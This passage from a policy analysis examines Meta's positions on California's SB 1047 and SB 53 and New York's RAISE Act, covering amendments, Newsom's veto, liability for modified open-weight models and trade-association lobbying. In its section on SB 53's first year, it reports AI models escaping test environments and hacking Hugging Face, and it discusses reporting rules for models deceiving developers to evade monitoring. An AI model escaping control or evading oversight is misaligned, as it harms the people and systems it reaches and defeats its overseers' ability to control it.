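That is a strong answer for Meta, which was never likely to give up its users and advertisers in California, but a weaker one for a foreign laboratory with no business there. Lofgren and Eshoo noted that someone could publish a modified model in another state and Californians could still download it. This was a reason to prefer a federal law, though it gave Meta no reason to move.

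Opponents could point to one real case. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. Lofgren cited this as proof that her fear was "not entirely speculative". The decision shows that Meta was willing to withhold a product from a very large market. But Meta did not have to move any researchers to do so, and its dispute in Europe was mostly about privacy law and training data. The case supports a prediction that Californians would have received some models late or not at all.

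Stoica predicted that Chinese doctoral students would go home and that other researchers would leave for the money in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. He added that this was already happening. If so, it had started before California had any such law, so the bill could not have been the cause.

Wiener's precedent, the 2018 privacy law, is useful evidence, but it is only one case. That law did not make a company responsible for disasters that other people might cause with its product, so SB 1047 could have had a different effect on investment. Neither side produced a study of how AI companies choose where to operate. The best available reason to doubt an exodus was that a company would have paid to move and still been covered by the bill.

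### Who obtained the August amendments?

Several of Meta's complaints became less important on 15 August, when Wiener announced his amendments. The news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the amendments as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Of the public statements by those three companies and Anthropic, only Anthropic's July letter can be matched to the changes item by item.

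| What Anthropic asked for | What happened | Who else had complained |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer penalties before any harm occurs | Mostly adopted; court orders before harm remained possible | Joe Patterson, an Assembly member, thought the penalties might be heavy-handed |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency received three of its tasks | California Chamber of Commerce |
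| Remove the references to perjury | Adopted | The Y Combinator letter |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for a clearer standard |
| Stop requiring a full list of tests before training | Adopted | California Chamber of Commerce |
| A fine-tuner becomes the developer at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million adopted alongside the computing threshold; no 10 percent rule | Open-source developers wanted clearer limits |
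| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Adopted | Startups and larger companies |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused | |

Anthropic told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was "halfway" between the version Anthropic had suggested and the original bill. It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

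The match does not prove that Anthropic alone caused each change. Wiener had told the Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, and Calvin credits the removal of the pricing rules to startups and larger companies. Still, Anthropic proposed specific changes to Wiener and promised its support if he made all of them. Meta is not known to have published any proposed text. Its complaints may have encouraged Wiener to compromise, but it is hard to attribute any particular clause to the company.

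Anthropic also disagreed with Meta on the main question. In the July letter, it argued that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable if a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent that. But AI developers can train a model to refuse to take part, so Anthropic argued that they had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses by other people and take reasonable measures against them. That duty was easier for Anthropic to accept because it kept its models on servers it controlled.

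The company with the clearest influence on the amendments therefore wanted to keep the principle that Meta disliked most, which helps explain why Meta still opposed the bill at the end of August. Other opponents did not change their positions either. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the "great improvements" but asked the Assembly to reject the bill. On 6 September, three weeks after Wiener had adopted a standard based on fault, the California Chamber of Commerce was still telling Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability".

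### What did Newsom object to?

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in a message to the state Senate on 29 September. His main complaint was that the bill chose models by their cost and the computing used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also criticised the bill for applying regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

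Newsom's third reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and he noted that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance on national security risks.

Newsom's veto message does not address the main objection in Sherman's letter, that developers would have to answer for what other people did with their models. It does not mention open source, open weights, fine-tuning or modified copies. It also does not mention startups or say that companies would leave the state, though Newsom did write that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that the bill might curtail innovation.

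| Meta's objection | In Newsom's message? |
|---|---|
| Duties over other people's modified copies | No |
| Less open release | No |
| No agreed tests or benchmarks | Partly; he wanted evidence and pointed to unfinished federal guidance |
| Harm to startups | No |
| Harm to innovation in California | Partly; he mentioned innovation but not departures |

His complaint about size could have worked against Meta, because a law that also covered dangerous smaller models might have included Llama 3.1 405B. Only the legislature could lower the $100 million condition, so state regulators could not have added cheaper models.

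The complaint about use was closer to what Meta's allies wanted. Daylami had told the privacy committee that the shutdown duty could affect harmless products built on a model and was "not a risk-based approach". A law based on use would probably put more responsibility on whoever deploys a model, which would suit a company that gives its models away. But regulating use is a difficult way to deal with the disasters in SB 1047. A developer has to decide whether to publish a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and a person who wants to build a weapon will not disclose that purpose.

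### How much of the veto was Meta's doing?

After SB 1047 passed, its opponents had to persuade only Governor Newsom. Wiener had told the July hearing that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century. Newsom heard from many opponents, including OpenAI, national and state business groups, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Meta added a short public statement on 29 August, and no letter from the company to the governor is publicly known.

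Newsom had also shown doubts before Sherman wrote to Wiener. At an AI symposium in May, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it "over regulated" or chased "a shiny object", although he said the state had an obligation to lead. Patterson said at the July hearing that the governor seemed to favour a hands-off approach, but added that he didn't know.

Members of Congress are at least as likely as Meta to be the source of Newsom's emphasis on evidence and on how immature the science is. Lofgren's letter to Wiener on 7 August had the same emphasis, and she and her colleagues wrote to Newsom eight days later. The veto message also shares a phrase with her letter. Newsom wrote that federal guidance would help "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Lofgren had used exactly those words. This is only a small clue, since the phrase is ordinary enough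 that the match could be a coincidence.

Meta could have influenced Newsom through other people. Lofgren cited Meta's decision on Europe as evidence, and several trade associations that Meta belonged to campaigned against the bill. But Mozilla and Stoica had reached similar views on open models without speaking for Meta, so the spread of the argument does not show who started it. Politicians also don't always publish the reasons that matter most to them, and Newsom may have worried about open models or the industry's reaction without saying so.

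The combined opposition probably made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Meta added to it as the best-known developer of open models. But Newsom would have had plenty of other critics to cite if Meta had said nothing, and most of his stated reasons were not Meta's. Records of private meetings between Meta and the governor's office might settle whether Meta's objections sank the bill, but the available evidence doesn't include them.

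He also rejected two arguments that could have protected the company from a later bill. He wrote "I disagree" in response to people who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in a problem that touched national security. He said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also convened a group of experts to advise on what a new law should contain.

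## How did Meta respond to SB 53, and what had changed in the bill?

Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI law, and called it "a positive step" when Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Senator Wiener had left out of SB 53 almost everything that Rob Sherman criticised in SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow their safety practices, but it does not set a level of safety that models must reach or require safeguards for copies that other people modify. Trade associations that Meta belonged to still wanted changes, and Meta set up political committees to influence state elections.

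### The expert report

After his veto, Newsom convened experts who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which offers principles for lawmakers rather than a draft bill. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and others check that evidence.

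Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The group proposed getting that evidence from the companies, which know most about their own models. It favoured public disclosure of risk assessments, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

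It also urged lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This suits open-weight developers, who often argue that their models add little risk.

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing service. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the experts had reported. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a stricter bill than the one Newsom signed. The July version required yearly outside audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered.

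Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September. He removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to redefine developers. The committee wrote that these and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. One change broadened the bill by lowering the number of people a disaster had to kill or seriously injure, from more than 100 in the July text to more than 50 in the final text.

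### What the law requires

The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or started a training run they intend to take past that figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Carnegie Endowment points out that most of the requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

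Meta's revenue is far above the threshold, so its status under the bill depends on how much compute it uses to train a model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model with enough compute to qualify, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to the July version. The bill therefore mostly concerned models Meta had yet to release.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

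- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes an attack by a human hacker who uses a model as an assistant, no matter how much damage the attack does. The July version had included models that assist in cyberattacks. SB 1047 had also covered a model that gave an attacker precise instructions.

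Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the state can penalise a company for breaking the framework it has in force, whereas nobody could penalise Meta and others for breaking the promises they made in Seoul in 2024.

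A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card containing this information satisfies the requirement.

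Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

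The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer with other duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that opponents had objected strongly to early drafts of these rules.

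Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but face no penalty under the penalty provision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking a systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects the Attorney General to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The criticism is fair, because the experts had wanted independent evaluation as well as disclosure, and without the audits much of the verification in "trust but verify" is left to chance.

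### What Wiener left out

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Reasonable care before release, including for modified copies | The developer follows its own published framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
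| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency could do it | The Department of Technology can only make recommendations |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $300 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $30 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalty required harm or an imminent risk, while SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for a missing document.

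In July the bill still required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The signed law doesn't mention shutdown, though a company might discuss it when explaining how it responds to incidents.

*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on developers. If a criminal used a modified Meta model in an attack, the state could penalise Meta for breaking its published framework or misleading the public, but not for the attack. Victims could still sue for negligence and might cite the framework as evidence of what Meta knew it should do.

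Most of Sherman's arguments against SB 1047 didn't apply to SB 53. The new law lets a developer describe whatever testing methods it uses, and a company can publish a model's weights if it discloses the risk honestly and follows its own framework.

### Who is the developer of a modified model?

SB 53 counts the compute for a model's original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies", so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its work into stages. If Meta trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. Any reinforcement learning used to develop Muse Spark Open would also count towards the threshold.

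The outcome is less clear when a second company does the later work. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, which seems to mean the person's own computing. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the final vote, gives this reading and concludes that a large company could avoid the law by licensing and customising someone else's model.

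A reader objected below the article that the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so a fine-tuner should be able to count it too. The wording gives this some support, because the definition of a developer refers back to the same rule. But anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a single rented chip would then become a frontier developer, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A court would probably prefer the first reading, which gives these results:

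| Original training by Meta | Later modification | Who has a frontier developer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Meta adds 3 × 10^25 | Meta |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Another company adds 3 × 10^25 | Probably nobody |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Another company adds 3 × 10^22 | Meta, for its original model |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Another company adds 1.5 × 10^26 | Meta for the original; the other company for its version |

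The second case is a gap in the law, because the finished model has had more than 10^26 FLOP of training but neither company has used that much on its own. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so even fewer developers who modify a model have duties. Meta also has no continuing duty to safeguard their copies.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when "deploying" a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, but it doesn't specify who must have made the modification. *More on SB 53* warned that the original developer of an open-weight model might have to update its report after a stranger, even an anonymous one, modified the model. It proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the signed law doesn't contain one, so some uncertainty remains.

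The risk to Meta looks small. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so if a stranger puts a modified copy online, the stranger has deployed it, not Meta. Developers must also explain in their own frameworks how they decide when their models have changed enough to need a new report. Still, the bill's supporters would have given up little by adding the sentence.

The original developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, which could include a disaster caused by someone else's fine-tuned copy. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't require it to monitor downloads. *SB 53 FAQs* likewise interprets the bill's July version as not penalising developers for misuse they could not have known about.

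Open release still counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. A large developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must therefore summarise its assessment of the catastrophic risks. Its framework has to describe cybersecurity only for unreleased weights.

### Meta's statement

Meta's position on SB 53 is known mainly from a short statement on the day Newsom signed it. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) gives the fullest version and attributes it to Christopher Sgro, a Meta spokesperson. He said Meta "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". He added that Meta looked forward to working with California's lawmakers on rules that protect consumers while "fueling innovation and economic growth".

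Sgro did not name any provision that Meta liked or disliked. Calling the bill a step towards balanced regulation implies that Meta did not think it fully achieved that balance. Sgro also did not mention open source, which had been central to Meta's statements on SB 1047.

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* introduced the same statement by saying that other AI developers "got behind" Wiener's effort. This overstates Meta's support, since Meta was praising a law that Newsom had already signed. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, when the legislature could still have rejected it. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* is more accurate, citing Politico's reporting that neither Meta nor OpenAI openly championed the bill.

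Politico's article described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta, but also reported that neither publicly opposed SB 53. Both could be true if the companies argued for changes in private. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

The available records don't show what part Meta played. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for legislative records on who had influenced the bill, the Senate Rules Committee supplied letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee relied on an exemption that allows it to withhold such records but doesn't require it to. Meta's quarterly lobbying filings don't help either, because they don't include positions.

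### The trade associations' letter

The committee's September analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Meta does not appear on any of its lists, for or against.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association were among the groups that opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. In a joint letter, they asked Wiener to make clear that a developer's obligations did not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They wrote that without this, it would be unclear who was accountable and companies would innovate less.

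That was close to Sherman's argument in 2024, but many companies that train or adapt models would want the same protection. Meta was a member of both CCIA and TechNet, but it did not sign the letter, and membership does not show that Meta requested or approved its paragraph on this point.

The letter's objection to the $500 million revenue threshold fits Meta's earlier statements less well. The associations argued that the threshold left out smaller developers of dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could quote the experts, who had cautioned against choosing developers by size for the same reason. Sherman had worried that regulation would harm small businesses, though he mostly meant firms that build on other companies' models. Large companies had an interest in making their smaller competitors follow the same rules.

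The associations also wanted better protection for trade secrets, no special whistleblower rules for AI and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error, but the law sets $1 million as the maximum and requires the fine to reflect how serious the violation was.

According to Tech Policy Press, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later asked Newsom to veto the bill. CCIA's position was harsher than Meta's public one. The public evidence doesn't establish that Meta left the opposition to its trade association so it could stay on good terms with the governor.

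### Meta's political committees

Meta announced two super PACs in the weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In August 2025, it announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, for state elections there, and in September, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere in the country. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

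Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, told Politico that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and block progress in AI, according to NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*. For the national committee, Meta cited concern about a growing patchwork of inconsistent state rules.

The committees show that Meta wanted state legislators who would regulate AI less, and that it was willing to spend money to elect them. That is compatible with its praise for one light law in September. The committees are not evidence that Meta opposed SB 53 in particular, because Rice did not mention the bill in the quoted remark, and California was also considering other AI legislation in 2025, including rules on chatbots for children.

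### National or state rules?

Meta's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is an argument for national rules. If each state sets its own definitions, deadlines and required documents, a company that offers the same model nationwide has to comply with all of them. The problem could be worse for open-weight models. A company can change how its own chatbot behaves in one state, but it can't control where people take model weights they have downloaded, so the strictest state's rules might determine what it releases everywhere.

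CSIS compared state bills with international rules and found that governments broadly agree on the approach but disagree on key definitions and on whom to cover, the kind of details that have held up legislation before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives an example from New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. SB 53 instead requires the risk to be foreseeable and material. The same model could pose a catastrophic risk under one test but not the other.

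Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported SB 53, arguing that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so this is a good reply to anyone who wants the states to wait for Congress, but it is weaker against a company that would accept state laws if they matched one another.

*SB 53 FAQs* answers the objection about cost by noting that the bill applied only to very large companies, and that the proposals in New York and Michigan had many of the same requirements. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for one state would need little extra work for the next. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, later listed California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. So the states did converge, though companies still have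 to track the differences between their laws.

SB 53 also makes some room for national rules. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if it is at least as strict. The Department of Technology must consider federal definitions when it recommends changes to the thresholds. The law also overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, so a developer does not face separate rules in San Francisco. OpenAI said the law created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government".

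The argument against a patchwork of state laws does not settle what a national law should contain. Meta could want a single law because it is simpler, or because it expects Congress to write a weaker one. Americans for Responsible Innovation would oppose a federal law that only copied SB 53, because SB 53 lacks verification. For a company of Meta's size, the cost of filing similar documents in three states is a poor reason to have no rules until a national law passes.

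### The law in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Meta already had a document similar to the one the law requires, a Frontier AI Framework it had published in February 2025 in line with its promise in Seoul. That framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 requires large developers to cover more than that, including the risks from their own internal use of a model.

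A model card like the one Meta released with Muse Spark Open can serve as a transparency report if it includes the required information. Meta might not legally need a report for that model, because it may be below the compute threshold. Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model, is more likely to be subject to the full set of duties. Its closed weights make no difference, because customers can use it through an API.

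In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, got onto the open internet and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack can also count if it amounts to a catastrophe, which means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

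The July 2025 version of the bill had a broader reporting rule, which covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. If the hack of Hugging Face caused any such loss, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under that version. Wiener removed those words in the September amendments, which were supposed to limit the duty to incidents that did real harm.

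On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, and it proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. The headline's claim that OpenAI once fought the law is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that it did not publicly oppose the bill in 2025.

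Meta had also disclosed a breakout, so it had the same reason to take a position, but there is no known public response from the company to OpenAI's proposal. The request came near the end of the legislative year. Newsom had until 30 September to sign bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

In November, a paper by Ziosi and others still listed incident reporting and the state's capacity to evaluate models among the parts of California's system that needed work. The state also had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it received. Cuéllar, who had co-led the expert group and since moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the paper, so it was partly assessing an approach he had helped design. The paper described SB 53 as a first step and warned that the state would have to prepare for AI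 systems that carry out AI research on their own.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. These will be the first official evidence of how the law is working, but they will be anonymised, so they may not reveal whether any of the incidents involved Meta.

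## What did Meta do about the bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts?

Meta is not known to have taken a public position in its own name on New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 or the Massachusetts proposal. It spent money on lobbying in New York, where several groups it belongs to asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. In June 2025 one of those groups repeated the argument about modified models. Hochul then had the act rewritten along the lines of SB 53. In 2026 the dispute in other states was mostly about whether outsiders should check a developer's work, and how often.

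### The RAISE Act as it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million.

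The RAISE bill's coverage did not depend on a company's revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* points out that the bill could therefore cover a laboratory with large training runs and no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence.

The act also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if it had similar abilities and its computing cost more than $5 million. A large developer could not have avoided the act by keeping its biggest model private and publishing only a distilled version.

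Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol and publish it with redactions. The protocol had to describe the company's tests and the protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". The company also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep detailed test records while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

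A large developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Reportable incidents included the theft or malicious use of a model's weights, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike the final SB 1047, the act let the state seek these penalties before anyone had been hurt. The state could also ask a court to stop a release.

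### Harm through another person's acts

The RAISE Act had nothing like SB 1047's "covered model derivative" and no threshold at which a fine-tuner took over responsibility. It dealt with other people's conduct in the definition of critical harm. If someone else inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only if:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
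- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The law firm Baker McKenzie described this clause as a legal defence. It would also have mattered before a release, because the release ban used the same definition. A developer deciding whether to publish a model could have disregarded any misuse that did not meet all three conditions.

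The act would not have covered the $600 million power-grid attack used earlier to illustrate SB 1047. The damage was too small, and an attack directed by a person counted only if it involved one of the listed weapons.

A biological attack is a harder case. Suppose Meta published a covered model, a stranger fine-tuned it on virus data, and the modified copy helped the stranger make a weapon that seriously injured 200 people. The state might well show that Meta's release was a substantial factor. Whether the misuse was a "probable consequence" would depend on how a court framed the question. If a million people downloaded the model and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of trying this, misuse by any particular person would be extremely unlikely. But the chance that at least one of them would try is

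1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

The act did not specify whether a court should consider one downloader or all of them.

The third condition matters most for open weights. It would be met if Meta could have prevented the harm by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. But if the stranger supplied the missing knowledge, perhaps only keeping the weights private would have prevented the harm. If a court treated that as an alternative design or a security measure, the clause would have given open-weight developers little protection. If not, the clause would have excused them in the situation Rob Sherman had complained about.

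So the clause addressed much of the objection to SB 1047 but left the decision to publish uncertain. The developer also still had to examine in its protocol whether someone could misuse or modify the model in ways that increased the risk. As in California, people who made small modifications did not take on a developer's duties.

### What connects Meta to the campaign

The most direct evidence is Meta's lobbying spending. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported on 3 December, while Hochul was still deciding on the RAISE Act, that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like it. This shows that Meta cared about such bills, but not what it asked for, which could have been a veto or the rewrite that Hochul eventually negotiated.

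Meta's lobbying in Washington that June reveals more about its aims. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* cites a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The House had passed a ten-year version, which could have made the RAISE Act unenforceable. But the moratorium covered far more than frontier models, so a company could support it without having any particular view of the RAISE Act.

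Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto the act, according to the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). CCIA and NetChoice, to which Meta also belongs, made the same request. All three associations have many members, and there is no public evidence that Meta asked them to take this position.

The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, ran the campaign closest to Meta's earlier arguments. In a letter to the legislature's leaders on 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025) called the act's obligations "unworkable" and said they would fall hardest on open-source development. The group signed the letter in its own name, without listing members.

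It campaigned against the bill again in the autumn, this time with advertisements. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, found that they began on 23 November, cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Those figures come from Meta's public ad library. The advertisements left out the earlier, detailed argument about open models. They ran under the headline "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and warned about the effect on a technology sector with 400,000 jobs.

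The alliance's members also include New York University, Cornell and other universities. Field asked several of them whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented before publication. A university could belong to the alliance without having approved its advertisements. Meta's position is somewhat different because it helped create the group, but that does not show that it commissioned or paid for the advertisements.

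Other opponents were more visible than Meta. Transformer found that by October the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Bores said he had shown drafts to the top AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some had engaged with it substantively. He criticized only the California venture capital groups that had refused to propose edits and then spent money to kill the bill. He did not name Meta as helpful or obstructive.

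Meta has made no publicly known statement for or against the RAISE Act. Sherman's letter gave the company's own reasons for opposing SB 1047, which can be compared with the bill's text, but in New York only its allies' reasons can be compared this way.

### Would the act have blocked open models?

The AI Alliance warned that the act would "likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. It also said the act would make open-source developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent".

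The second claim does not account for the third condition in the clause on other people's acts, which excluded harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The alliance knew about the clause, because elsewhere in the letter it complained that the exclusions rested on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent a harmful use. Negligence law has long used those concepts, but applying them to published model weights was new. The alliance would have had a better argument if it had said that developers could not tell whether keeping the weights private counted as a reasonable way to prevent harm.

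The act also did not require developers to plan for what the letter called "an indefinite range of downstream uses". The advocacy group Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, replied that developers had to test only for a narrow set of very severe risks. It also said that the security requirements applied only to models within the developer's control and that nothing in the act was incompatible with open source.

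Encode was right about the security requirements but overstated its case when it added that the act did "not include developer liability for misuse of derivative models". The act had no separate rule on derivatives, but critical harm included harm that a developer's release had "materially enabled", which could cover harm from a dangerous modified copy. The state would have had to meet the three conditions first.

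The prediction of a ban was exaggerated for the models of the time, because no Llama model then available for download is known to have passed the compute threshold. The alliance's warning was more reasonable for a future open model with serious biological abilities and no safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. The release ban might have kept such a model's weights private, as under SB 1047.

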